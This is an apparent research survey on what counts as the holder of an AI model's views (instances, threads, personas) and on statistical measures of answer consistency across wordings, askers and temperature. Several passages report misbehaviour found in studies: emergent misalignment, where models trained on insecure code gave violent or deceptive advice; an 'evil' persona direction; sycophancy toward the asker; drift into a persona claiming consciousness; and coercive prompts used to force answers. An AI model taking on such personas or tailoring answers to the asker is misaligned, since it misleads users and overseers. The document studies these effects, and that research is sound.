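A conversation instance may not last for the whole conversation. Some chatbots send easy messages to a fast model and hard ones to a reasoning model, so an instance can end partway through without the user noticing. Chalmers therefore prefers the *thread*, a series of instances in which each is the successor of the one before. An instance is the successor of another if the system passes it the conversation so far as context. This relation is roughly one of memory, and it holds even when the model changes.

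Beckmann and Butlin conclude that if a new model takes over partway through a conversation, the conversation contains two minds in succession, because too little survives the switch. The new model receives the text but can't use the old model's internal results, so it reads the transcript from the beginning and computes its own. Congdon suggests that one could alternate between two models at every token, and expects that the text would still be coherent. Congdon concludes that threads, if they exist at all, exist at the scale of single tokens.

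The dispute makes no difference for Model C's 100 short conversations, because either way there are 70 supporters and 30 opponents, and none contradicts itself. But suppose a fast model answers yes to a user's question, and then a reasoning model answers no to a follow-up in the same thread. On the thread view, the thread has changed its mind, whereas on the instance view a second holder disagrees with the first.

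### Whether anyone lasts through a conversation

Birch thinks that no single entity holds a view throughout a conversation, and calls users' sense of a lasting companion the *persisting interlocutor illusion*. Each step in a conversation is a separate processing event, and only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect it to the next. Birch compares this to a clinic where patients see a different doctor each time. Giving each new doctor a full transcript of the earlier appointments would not make them the same doctor. On this view, one step might have a momentary belief about assisted dying, but nothing would hold that belief from the first message to the tenth.

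Beckmann and Butlin reply that the connection is much richer. As a network processes a token, it stores intermediate results at every layer. When it reaches a later token, a mechanism called *attention* finds the most relevant stored results and feeds them into the new computation. In Llama 3 70B, a Meta model much smaller than frontier systems, the prediction at token 101 can draw on 100 earlier positions through 8 attention units in each of 80 layers. That makes 64,000 channels, each carrying 128 numbers.

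Some of this information resembles an intention. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Activity representing "rabbit" appeared at the line break, before Claude began the new line, and influenced the words that led to the ending "starving rabbit". A different model that took over halfway through the line might plan a different rhyme.

Birch could answer that the network computes all these results from the transcript and the weights, so a fresh copy could compute them again. When a conversation moves to another server, the new server usually does this, running the transcript through the same weights and getting almost exactly the same results. Beckmann and Butlin say this continuity can be seen as interrupted but not broken. This recomputation also weakens the comparison with doctors. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and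 the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, point out that two running copies of a model have the same dispositions, while two doctors do not. If the second doctor were a duplicate of the first, memories included, we would presumably accept that the patient was dealing with a psychologically continuous person.

Birch also argues that a model's state at one step leaves much of its next state undetermined, partly because of the random draws. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares this to someone who assigns a 50 per cent chance to having pizza, 20 per cent to playing with the dog and 10 per cent to going for a walk, then does whatever a random draw selects. If the draw selects the walk, we still consider them the same person.

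Keeling and Street think it is a mistake to look for the holder inside the computation, as these replies do, because a character emerges between a user and one or more models as each side predicts the other. They rely on Daniel Dennett's idea of a *real pattern*, which is one that allows a more efficient description of the data than listing every detail. In the Game of Life, simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off, and a shape called a glider travels across the grid. Someone who knows about gliders can predict where one will be without working out every cell. Keeling and Street argue that a character's beliefs and desires similarly let us predict a conversation that nobody could predict from the underlying computation. If interpretationism is correct, that is enough for the character to have a mind, whichever models take part.

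Not every character passes this test. When two people play Dungeons & Dragons as a ruthless queen and a long-winded bard, we can predict the game more simply by attributing minds only to the players than by attributing them to the characters as well. Keeling and Street deny that a chatbot's character can be explained away like this, either as a user's private pretence or as a part played by a model that has a mind. Their account fits Model C's consistency within each conversation, since each asker helps to create the character that answers. But it doesn't identify a single entity that answered all ten askers.

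### What researchers have found about personas

A character can also change within one conversation and reappear in thousands of others. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) presents an early version of the role-play account. On the related *simulator* picture, a model is an engine that can produce any number of short-lived characters. Beckmann and Butlin survey later experiments that found more structure than this picture suggests.

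While training a model to write insecure code for another experiment, Jan Betley asked it about its alignment and was surprised when it claimed to be misaligned. Betley and colleagues then trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began to express anti-human views and give violent or deceptive advice in answers unrelated to programming, while models trained on secure code did not. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. In a related experiment, researchers trained a model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files, and the model then named Hitler as a dinner guest.

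*Persona vectors* appear to explain this. At each layer, a network's activity is a long list of numbers, and a persona vector is a direction, or a way of changing many of those numbers together, that corresponds to a trait. Chen and colleagues found each direction by prompting models to show a trait and then to suppress it, and taking the difference in activity. Adding activity along the direction strengthened the trait, and subtracting it weakened the trait. They found directions for evil, sycophancy (shifting an answer toward what the asker seems to want) and hallucination, and in further analyses for optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour. Training on insecure code moves a model along the evil direction, apparently because that is an easier way to fit the examples than learning a narrow habit. The capacity for malicious advice must already have been in the model's weights, since the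 new examples contained only code.

Lu and colleagues had three open models answer questions as 275 characters, from analyst to ghost, and averaged the models' internal activity for each character. Four directions in that activity explained 70 per cent of the variation between characters in Google's Gemma 2 27B, eight in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. The main direction ran from characters like a teacher or librarian to characters like a ghost or demon, and Lu and colleagues named it the *Assistant Axis*.

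They also followed Qwen along this axis during a conversation that kept returning to the model's own experience. Qwen gradually moved away from the assistant end and began to say it was conscious. Chalmers has received many emails from people who believe they have met an entity like this, which he calls "Aura". When Lu and colleagues stopped the activity from drifting too far, the Aura behaviour disappeared. Beckmann and Butlin then took a Qwen conversation that had already reached Aura and edited only the stored results from the model's earlier replies. They asked ten times who it was, with and without the edit. The unedited model always called itself a ghost in the machine, while the edited model always called itself a language model. So a character persists partly because the network uses its own earlier activity.

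It is uncertain whether characters form separate groups or vary continuously. Beckmann and Butlin propose that models settle into a few stable regions, with partial evidence for an assistant, an evil persona and Aura. The map of 275 characters comes from one study of fairly small models. A role assigned in a prompt may also change a model less deeply than a persona does. Sturgeon and colleagues found that models playing historical figures mostly kept their internal representations of what was true, whereas emergent misalignment changed these more widely. A model that argues like Charles Darwin may therefore still be the ordinary assistant playing a role.

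### Personas as holders

Beckmann and Butlin use these findings to propose two more candidates. On the *instance-persona* view, a holder is a stretch of one conversation with one persona, so when the persona changes from the assistant to Aura, one mind ends and another begins. The advantage is coherence, since a conversation instance that gives kind advice in the morning and malicious advice in the afternoon has no single set of values, but each of its personas may.

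One objection to the instance-persona view is that people survive changes of character. Phineas Gage, a railway worker, became impulsive and difficult after an iron rod went through his brain. Friends said he was "no longer Gage", but we usually think of him as one man throughout. Part of the reason is that he kept the same body, which matters less for something that moves between data centres. Memory is harder to dismiss, because Gage remembered his earlier life and Aura likewise has access to everything the assistant stored. Anyone who holds the instance-persona view has to accept that a mind can begin its existence with somebody else's memories.

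On the *model-persona* view, the holder is the machinery in a model that produces one persona, wherever that machinery is active. If a user grows attached to the persona Aura, loses the account, and coaxes the same model back into the same character, it is natural to say that the user has recovered Aura to some extent. But the two conversations share no memories, and the view works only if personas have boundaries clear enough for us to identify them again. Two Auras might also hold contradictory beliefs because their users told them different news. Beckmann and Butlin regard these as branches of one mind with different experiences, comparable to a person who believes different things at different times.

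That defence works less well for Model C, because the asker's identity is rarely evidence about whether assisted dying should be legal. If the three askers bring out a different persona, two holders disagree, and each may be consistent. If all ten askers get the same persona, then on the model-persona view one holder gives incompatible answers, and its stable trait may be sycophancy. The answers alone can't distinguish these cases, but the model's activity along the persona directions might.

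### The cost of slicing finely

If each conversation has its own holder of views, any inconsistency between conversations can be explained as different holders having different views. But attributing a view to one of these holders predicts very little. Someone who learns that one instance of Model C supports assisted dying can predict what that instance will say next, but not what the next user will hear. A holder that answers only one question is trivially consistent, because it has no other answer to contradict.

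Treating each conversation as a separate holder also hides the differences between the three invented models, since each model becomes 70 supporters and 30 opponents. The explanation for which kind a user meets then concerns how the weights produce holders, not what any holder believes. Researchers who choose the conversation as the holder therefore need to ask several related questions within each conversation to test whether the holder is consistent. They also need to describe separately how views vary between conversations.

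The law faces a similar problem. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a home assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself and calls in agents from other companies to speed up the internet connection. Three months later, the FBI asks who used a defence contractor's network without permission, but some of the agents no longer exist, so a penalty can't deter them. Arbel and colleagues want the law to hold units accountable if they last and have stable goals, but they doubt that a single model, instance or thread reliably meets both conditions.

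### When to make a claim about the default assistant

For many purposes, it is most useful to attribute the view to the default assistant persona, the character that post-training makes most likely when nobody has asked for another. Most users talk to this character. Developers also shape it deliberately, as Anthropic does with a published constitution that describes Claude's character and values. They can therefore take responsibility for the persona and try to change it.

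We can say that a model holds a view without deciding which entity persists. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, compares recognising Claude's manner to recognising an unfamiliar guitar solo as typical of David Gilmour. A listener can be right about the style even if someone else is playing. In the same way, several instances can share a character, and one instance can lose it. Loi proposes removing Claude's name and pet phrases, then testing whether people still recognise its character in unfamiliar tasks, and wants any such test to specify the model version. Similar conditions make sense for a political view. "The default assistant supports legal assisted dying" is informative if a named version of the model gives the same answer across new conversations, wordings and askers.

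Model C does not meet that standard even if all ten askers talk to the default assistant. An accurate report would say that its answer depends on the asker, and would describe the three who are told no. The view also shouldn't be attributed to the default persona when a company has replaced that persona. A hospital that gives the assistant its own name, character and instructions needs to know what that character tells patients, so it should test the assistant with those instructions in place.

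## Measuring how far the answers agree

Researchers use several measures to check whether a default assistant gives "the same answer" across conversations, wordings and askers. Models A, B and C get identical scores on the simplest ones.

The calculations below treat the proportions already given for the three models as true probabilities, so Model A has exactly a 0.7 chance of answering yes on every version. A fourth invented model, Model D, answers yes 90 per cent of the time on five versions and 50 per cent on the other five, which also averages 70 per cent.

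### Measures that pool all the answers

*Majority share* is the proportion of answers that match the more common answer. If *p* is the proportion of yeses, the majority share is max(*p*, 1 − *p*), which ranges from 0.5 for an even split to 1 when all the answers agree. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) uses it to measure how consistently a model predicts one voter's choice over repeated runs. All four invented models have a majority share of 0.7.

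Small samples inflate the majority share. Three yes-or-no answers can't split evenly, so a model equally likely to say yes or no averages 0.75 over three samples, and any model scores 1 on a single sample. The majority share also doesn't show which answer was more common, so ten yeses to one wording and ten noes to another both score 1.

A majority can also arise by chance. In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) drew 30 samples per prompt and counted an answer as reliable only if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the proportion of yeses excluded both 0.45 and 0.55. If Model A said yes 21 times in 30, its answer would fail this test, because the interval would run from about 0.53 to 0.87. If it said yes 70 times in 100 to the same version, its answer would pass. Whether a model counts as reliable therefore depends partly on how many samples the researchers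 draw.

*Pairwise agreement* is the chance that two answers drawn at random match:

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

The chance that two answers agree is 0.58 for all four models. If *p* is the chance of a yes, the chance that two answers differ is 2*p*(1 − *p*), or 0.42. This is twice the variance of a yes-or-no answer, *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.21.

*Entropy* measures how unpredictable an answer is, in bits:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

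Here *p_k* is the proportion of answers that choose option *k*. Entropy is 0 if the answer is always the same and 1 bit if two answers are equally likely. All four models have 0.88 bits. With four options the maximum is 2 bits, so entropies from questions with different numbers of options are not directly comparable. Entropy also ignores the order of the options, so an even split between "agree" and "strongly agree" has the same entropy, 1 bit, as an even split between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree". Entropy rises with temperature, as it did in all six settings tested in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026).

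### Separating the versions

The four models differ only in where the variation lies, so a useful measure has to keep track of which version produced each answer. Let *p_v* be the chance of a yes on version *v*, let *V* be the number of versions, and let *p̄* be the average of the *p_v*. The total variance then splits into two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{V}\sum_v p_v(1-p_v) + \frac{1}{V}\sum_v (p_v-\bar p)^2$$

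The total variance is the average variance within a version plus the variance between versions. The *variance share* of the versions is the variance between versions divided by the total. For Model D, the variance within a version is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 on five versions and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on the others, which averages 0.17. Each version's probability is 0.2 away from the mean of 0.7, so the variance between versions is 0.2² = 0.04. The share is 0.04/0.21, or 19 per cent.

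| Measure | Model A | Models B and C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority share, all answers | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Pairwise agreement, all answers | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Entropy, all answers | 0.88 bits | 0.88 bits | 0.88 bits |
| Total variance | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Pairwise agreement within a version | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Average entropy within a version | 0.88 bits | 0 bits | 0.73 bits |
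| Variance within versions | 0.21 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Variance between versions | 0 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Variance share between versions | 0% | 100% | 19% |

How often pairs of answers disagree gives a quicker estimate of the share of variation due to wording. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, put factual and mathematical questions to four models in seven equivalent wordings and sampled five answers to each wording. On a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, two answers from Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6 per cent of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2 per cent of the time when it was different. The rate of disagreement is twice the variance, so wording accounts for about 1 − 6.6/17.2, or 62 per cent, of the variation on a given question. Answers to different wordings disagreed more often than answers to the same wording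 in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test.

Models B and C still have identical scores, because the calculation does not depend on what distinguishes the versions. To separate the effects of wording and asker, a researcher has to test every wording with every asker. The variance then splits into parts due to wording, asker, and particular combinations of the two, plus the spread that remains when both are fixed.

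### Comparing whole distributions of answers

A question may allow more than two answers, and then each version has a distribution over all of them. *Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares two such distributions, *P* and *Q*, with their average, *M*:

$$JS(P,Q) = \tfrac12 KL(P\|M) + \tfrac12 KL(Q\|M), \qquad KL(P\|M) = \sum_k P_k \log_2 \frac{P_k}{M_k}$$

The measure is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. It is 1 between one of Model B's yes wordings and one of its no wordings, but only 0.15 between a 90 per cent version and a 50 per cent version of Model D.

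In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) developed measures that later work has often followed. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) still uses some of them. The 2023 study gave 28 models 1,367 short moral scenarios, each with two possible actions. In 687 scenarios one action was clearly better, such as slowing down for a pedestrian instead of accelerating, and the other 680 had no obvious answer. The study presented each scenario in six forms, combining three templates with two orders of the actions, and sampled five or ten answers per form at a temperature of 1.

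They first grouped together all the texts that expressed a preference for the same action, so that "I would slow down" and "Action 1" counted as one answer. Averaging the resulting probabilities over the six forms gave what they call the *marginal action likelihood*, and its entropy measures the total uncertainty. They then used two further measures to find out where the uncertainty came from. *QF-E* is the average entropy within a question form. *QF-C*, or question-form consistency, is 1 minus the average *KL* divergence of each form from the mean of all the forms. The three measures are connected:

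$$H(\bar p) = \text{QF-E} + (1 - \text{QF-C})$$

This is the entropy version of the split in variance. Model A has a QF-E of 0.88 and a perfect QF-C of 1, while Model B has a QF-E of 0 and a QF-C of 0.12.

Several of the smallest models were surprisingly unsure about the obvious scenarios, and the split revealed two patterns that the pooled entropy could not distinguish. Three small OpenAI models were fairly certain under any one form of the question but changed their answers between forms, as Model B does. Small models from Google and BigScience were about equally unsure whichever form they received, like Model A. Scherrer and colleagues found the first pattern hard to interpret, because such a model seems to have a definite belief each time, but the belief depends on the form of the question.

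Their cut-offs are less useful than the measures. They called a model certain if its QF-E was below 0.7, roughly an 80–20 split, and consistent if its QF-C was above 0.6. Model D, with a QF-E of 0.73 and a QF-C of 0.85, would count as uncertain and consistent, like Model A, even though changes in wording shift Model D's chance of a yes from 0.5 to 0.9.

Jensen–Shannon figures from different studies may be on different scales, so a reader needs to know which formula produced them. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), whose paper *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* is the source of the 8,000-question test described earlier, measure how far each distribution is from a central one. They put the maximum for two answers at about 0.46, which a model reaches by switching completely from one side to the other. This is the square root of the divergence calculated with natural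 logarithms. With base-2 logarithms and no square root, the same switch scores 0.31, and on Scherrer and colleagues' formula it scores 1.

None of these measures takes the order of the answers into account. A model that always says "agree" to one wording and always "strongly agree" to another has a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 1, the same as if it had moved to "strongly disagree". *Wasserstein distance* is the average number of steps by which answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other:

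$$W(P,Q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} |F_P(k) - F_Q(k)|$$

*K* is the number of options and *F*(*k*) is the proportion of answers at or below step *k*. On a four-point scale without a neutral option, "agree" is one step from "strongly agree" and two steps from "strongly disagree". With only yes and no, the distance is the difference between the two proportions of yes answers, which is 0.4 for Model D's two kinds of version.

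The weakness of Wasserstein distance is that it treats all steps along the answer scale as equal. Moving from "disagree" to "agree" counts the same as moving from "agree" to "strongly agree", though only the first changes sides. A questionnaire may also give some items more weight than others. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed the scoring of the Political Compass, a popular online test with 62 statements. On average, moving from one extreme answer to the other shifts the final score by 1.11 points for an economic item but only 0.47 for a social one.

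### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement looks impressive when a model gives nearly everything the same answer. Suppose a model agrees with 95 per cent of statements, choosing at random and paying no attention to what they say. Its answers to two wordings of a statement will still match 90.5 per cent of the time. Chance-corrected measures allow for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

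Chance-corrected measures of agreement give a score of 0 when answers agree no more than chance would produce, and 1 when they agree perfectly. Cohen's kappa compares two sets of answers, and Krippendorff's alpha can compare more. Ceron and colleagues put 239 policy statements to six older models, using six prompt templates. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B both had an alpha of 0.78, but GPT-3.5 gave the same answer under all six templates on 82.8 per cent of the statements, and Llama on only 74.8 per cent. The alphas may match because GPT-3.5 favoured one answer more heavily, which would raise the agreement expected by chance.

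The correction for chance agreement is undefined if a model answers yes to every statement, because observed and chance agreement are both 1 and the formula gives 0/0. Such a model scores perfectly on every uncorrected measure, so Ceron and colleagues also tested negated statements. A model that responds to meaning should reverse its answer when a statement is negated, giving a kappa near −1. Their human participants scored −0.69, and Llama 2 70B scored only −0.36.

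Within a single question, a high kappa is a bad sign because it means the answer depends heavily on the version asked. A kappa of 1 would mean that the version completely determines the answer. Two of Model D's answers to the same version match with probability 0.66, compared with 0.58 for any two of its answers, so kappa is (0.66 − 0.58)/0.42 = 0.19, which is the same as the variance share.

### What a variance share can hide

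If a model always says no to one wording in a thousand and always says yes to the rest, the share of variance due to wording is 100 per cent. The total variance is only about 0.001, so the share is misleading without the total.

The share also depends on what researchers measure. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), prompts explained 36 per cent of the variance in the originality of the models' ideas but 4 per cent of the variance in the number of ideas. Repeated sampling explained 11 per cent of the variance in originality and 34 per cent of the variance in number. A model therefore has no single degree of sensitivity to wording that applies across tasks.

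Even on one question, the choice of wordings affects the result. If five of Model B's ten wordings had been of the kind that leads it to disagree, it would have agreed 50 times in 100. Scherrer and colleagues gave every wording equal weight, but they point out that nobody has a natural distribution of the ways people ask a question, so the analyst has to choose one.

Sampling error can also make wording seem to matter more than it does. If Model A answered ten times per version, it would by chance say yes eight times on some versions and six on others. These differences would average about 0.021 in variance, and an analyst who didn't correct for them would attribute a tenth of the total to wording. The correction is to subtract the variance that sampling alone would produce. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) does this with analysis of variance, a standard method for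 estimating how much each factor contributes.

Refusals need a separate scoring rule. When a model gave no valid answer to a scenario in one question form, Scherrer and colleagues recorded a likelihood of 0.5, so a consistent refusal looked like complete indecision. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, left the variance undefined for consistent refusals. In their test, Llama 3.1 8B refused to rate the justifiability of abortion under all 30 system prompts, and recording zero variance would have made it look perfectly reliable on that question.

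How much variation is acceptable depends on the differences a study is meant to detect. Nguyen and Ahmad asked twelve models ten questions from international values surveys. For each model and question, they added the standard deviation across repeated samples to the standard deviation across prompts, then divided the sum by the standard deviation between models. The result exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42 per cent). In those cases, a single answer could not reliably distinguish the model from the group average. Adding the two standard deviations is deliberately cautious, and a more varied group of models would have lowered the ratio. A low ratio also doesn't show that the answers reflect a value, since a stable answer can have other causes.

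### Error bars

A standard error is roughly how far an average would move if researchers repeated the study. For 100 independent answers with 70 yeses, it is √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 0.046, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.61 to 0.79. That interval is correct for Model A. But Model B gives the same answer all ten times it sees a wording, so its 100 answers provide only ten independent observations, seven yeses and three noes. Counting each wording as one observation gives a standard error of about 0.15 and an interval of about 0.40 to 1.00. Because that interval extends below 0.5, Model B might well say no to most of the wordings that people could use.

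The general formula, for *V* versions and *n* samples of each, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{Vn}}$$

The formula gives about 0.08 for Model D. (Estimating the variance between versions from a sample of ten requires dividing by nine, which raises the figures slightly.) Increasing *n* reduces only the second term. If researchers asked Model B each question 1,000 times instead of ten, the naive standard error would fall to 0.005, but the correct one would still be 0.15.

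Errors of this size occur in practice. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the standard error for a reading test tripled when passages, each shared by many questions, were treated as the units. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that naive standard errors were 53 to 70 per cent too small in tests of safety and ideology. In the safety test, the choice of grading models was the largest source of variance, while the wording of the grading prompt hardly mattered. A study that uses a model to classify free-text answers should therefore treat the grader as another factor.

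The correct error bar depends on which wordings the claim covers. If a hospital will only ever use these ten wordings, equally often, Model B's average is exactly 0.7 and needs no error bar. Messing treats wordings as a random sample because the aim is usually to generalise to wordings that nobody tested. But ten wordings that a researcher happened to think of are not a random sample, so even 0.15 may be too small.

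Adding wordings helps more than adding repeats. With 100 wordings asked once each, Model B's standard error would be 0.046 for the same number of calls, and Model A's would be no worse than before. But one answer per wording can't distinguish the models, since both would give about 70 yeses and 30 noes. *Brittlebench* (2026), which splits variance into parts for question, wording and repeated run, therefore treats its simpler two-part estimate for wording as an upper limit. Separating the effect of wording from variation between repeated runs requires asking some of the wordings at least twice.

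### BiAxisBias

In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) tested on real models how much more wording matters than repetition, and how best to use a fixed number of calls. They used 200 statements expressing stereotypes, 20 in each of ten categories such as age, religion and disability. They varied the task, the role assigned to the model, the person or institution said to hold the belief, and the emotional tone. Each factor had five settings with 20 templates per setting, and a neutral baseline brought the total to 401 templates. They ran every statement through every template on eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which produced 641,600 responses.

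To test the effect of wording, the researchers asked each model at temperature 0 whether it agreed with each statement. They worded the question in five equivalent ways, including "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Is this a statement you agree with?" In 274 of 1,600 combinations of model and statement, or 17.1 per cent, the yes-or-no answer changed at least once.

Identical calls can differ even at temperature 0, so Gan and colleagues also repeated one prompt three times for 320 of the combinations and compared the results with every possible set of three wordings. Answers changed in an average of 10.5 per cent of cases across three wordings and in 6.3 per cent across three identical calls, so wording does not explain all of the instability.

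The size of the gap is uncertain. Gan and colleagues estimated it at 4.25 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.97 to 7.47 when they treated the 320 combinations as independent. Answers from one model may resemble each other, so they also grouped the combinations by model, which widened the interval to −0.53 to 8.97. The gap for individual models ranged from −8.25 to +15 points. The result is good evidence about these 320 combinations but weak evidence about models in general, for the same reason that Model B's 100 answers are weak evidence about other wordings.

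To study smaller audits, they used the 18 settings in which the model made a comparable choice. They averaged each model's answers over all 360 templates and 200 statements, then simulated 10,000 audits of each kind from the existing responses to see how closely an audit with only 200 responses per model could recover this average.

| How the audit spends 200 responses | Average error | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
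|---|---|---|
| One template, all 200 statements | 10.63 points | 20.6% |
| Random combinations of template and statement | 1.86 points | 4.8% |
| Spread evenly over the 18 settings | 1.75 points | 5.5% |

Covering more settings produced nearly all of the gain. For an audit of the same size, the error fell from 10.63 points with one setting to 6.28 with four, 3.80 with nine and 1.85 with all 18. Carefully balancing the settings reduced the error by only 0.11 points compared with choosing them at random, and put slightly more pairs of models in the wrong order.

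This strongly supports spreading calls widely when the aim is an average over many settings. It is less clear that the average describes a view, because the question differs between some settings. None of the 200 prompts that offered a choice between two people in a story directly asked whether the model agreed with the stereotype. In a pilot with five selected statements and three models, the models rejected the stereotype all 15 times when asked directly, yet chose the stereotyped person in 14 of 15 stories. In another experiment, models had to give a choice and a reason, and the two conflicted in 34.2 per cent of 7,959 responses. One model completed a sentence about who is better suited to careers in science and technology with "man", then called the sentence an inaccurate stereotype. An average over tasks like these can estimate overall behaviour precisely and still combine answers that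 endorse a stereotype with answers that merely complete a task.

### Why temperature zero does not help

Setting the temperature to 0 to remove the noise would hide Model A's uncertainty, because if it answers in one word, it will always say yes. Model B will still say no to the same three wordings.

Temperature 0 can exaggerate the effect of wording. Suppose a model has a 0.55 chance of answering yes to five versions of a question and a 0.45 chance for the other five. At temperature 1, wording accounts for 1 per cent of the variance. At temperature 0, the model always says yes to the first five and no to the others, so wording accounts for all of the variance. Miller gives a more general example, in which the chance of a yes is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Moving to temperature 0 removes the variance within questions but triples the variance between them, from 1/12 to 1/4.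 The average can also shift. If the chances are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the proportion of yeses rises from 2/3 to 3/4.

Real models show the same pattern. Faghih and colleagues found that at temperature 0, repeated runs of one wording differed in correctness in at most 4.9 per cent of cases, while different wordings differed in up to 16.4 per cent. Nguyen and Ahmad ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 at deterministic settings, and its answers to each question did not vary across repeated samples. But when they asked how justifiable homosexuality is, 25 of 29 alternative system prompts produced a different rating from the one given under the first system prompt.

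The choice of temperature matters less when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models answered 500 survey questions at a temperature of 1, and the most common result was the same option in all four runs. Using temperature 0 barely changed the main estimates. But researchers can't know that a model is this consistent until they have sampled it at a higher temperature. Miller recommends leaving the temperature alone and drawing more samples, or reading the probabilities directly when a model gives its answer in the first token.

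## Varying the wording, answer format and language

Model B answers no to three out of ten wordings. This is evidence against a settled view only if all ten wordings mean the same thing. Researchers therefore have to write versions that a person with a settled view would answer the same way, and check that the versions are equivalent.

### Versions that should not change the answer

The safest way to vary the wording is to keep the statement fixed and change only the words around it, such as replacing "What is your opinion on the following proposition?" with "What is your view on the following proposition?" Paraphrasing the statement is riskier because its meaning can change. Moore and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase their questions and then checked the English paraphrases by hand. Among 657 cases on controversial topics, they found three paraphrases that changed the meaning. One changed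 a question about whether the government should provide a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants into a question about whether offering one was the government's responsibility. Someone could think the government should provide a path without thinking it has a responsibility to do so.

Translation needs similar care. When Moore and colleagues translated a question, they kept the country the same, so a question about American policy was still about American policy in Japanese. If the country had changed too, a different answer might have reflected the new country rather than the new language.

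A reversed statement should reverse the answer. Besides negating statements, as described earlier, Ceron and colleagues replaced the main verb or adjective with its opposite, for example changing "raise" to "lower".

Some versions of a question are meant to change the answer. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* took dilemmas in which an agent must break a moral rule to prevent some harm, and added details that people usually think matter. The additions spelled out the harm that breaking the rule would prevent, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with the agent's family. Most of them made the 22 models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. In a survey of 132 people, similar additions shifted answers by 8 to 12 points. People responded most to the family version, whereas most of the models responded most to the stated consequences.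 A model that ignored all three additions would be leaving out things that people weigh, so its unchanged answers wouldn't make it more consistent than people.

To tell the two kinds of version apart, a researcher can reasonably ask whether someone could defend giving different answers by pointing to the difference between the versions. For example, a person could defend changing their answer because one version involved their own child, but not because it contained a comma.

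People will disagree about borderline cases, so it helps to test the versions on human readers. Moore and colleagues showed sets of paraphrases to 546 annotators and asked whether all the questions in a set asked the same thing. They said yes more often than chance, but that is a weak standard. Having the same person answer every version is more informative. Ceron and colleagues did this with six students, whose answers to paraphrases matched almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.90). The students were less reliable at reversing their answers when the statement was negated, so we should not expect a model to do so perfectly, even on a careful negation test.

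### The dispute of 2024

Early studies disagreed about whether models pass such tests. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found 12 earlier papers that gave language models the Political Compass, an online test with 62 statements. Ten of them used prompts meant to make the model choose one of the four listed answers. When Röttger and colleagues left out that instruction, four of their ten models never chose a listed answer. The model that chose one most often, a version of Mistral 7B, did so for about three quarters of the statements.

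They then tried several prompts to force a choice. The mildest told the model to answer only with the label. A stronger one said that the asker would otherwise lose their job, and the strongest added that the asker's grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 gave a valid answer at least 80 per cent of the time under every prompt, while the two GPT-4 versions hardly ever did. Meta's Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but not the prompts that mentioned these consequences.

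To test wording, Röttger and colleagues ran ten versions of the opening question at temperature 0 on the two models that complied most, a Mistral 7B and a GPT-3.5. Mistral's answers contradicted each other on 14 of the 62 statements, and GPT-3.5's on 23. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", and disagreed when asked for its "view". Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass, but they moved further within it than the distance between the test's 2020 placements of Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

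Finally, the researchers asked for free text, such as a blog post taking a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model showed the reverse pattern on any statement. This suggests that the format itself pushes answers toward agreement or disagreement, whatever the statement is about.

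Moore and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion using the 8,000 questions described earlier. They compared answers across paraphrases, translations, multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and related questions on the same topic. The last comparison is the weakest test of consistency, because a person may think euthanasia is morally acceptable and still oppose legalising it. The researchers measured inconsistency on a scale where a complete reversal scores about 0.46. Within a topic, human participants averaged 0.29 and Llama 3 70B averaged 0.19. Llama scored about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights.

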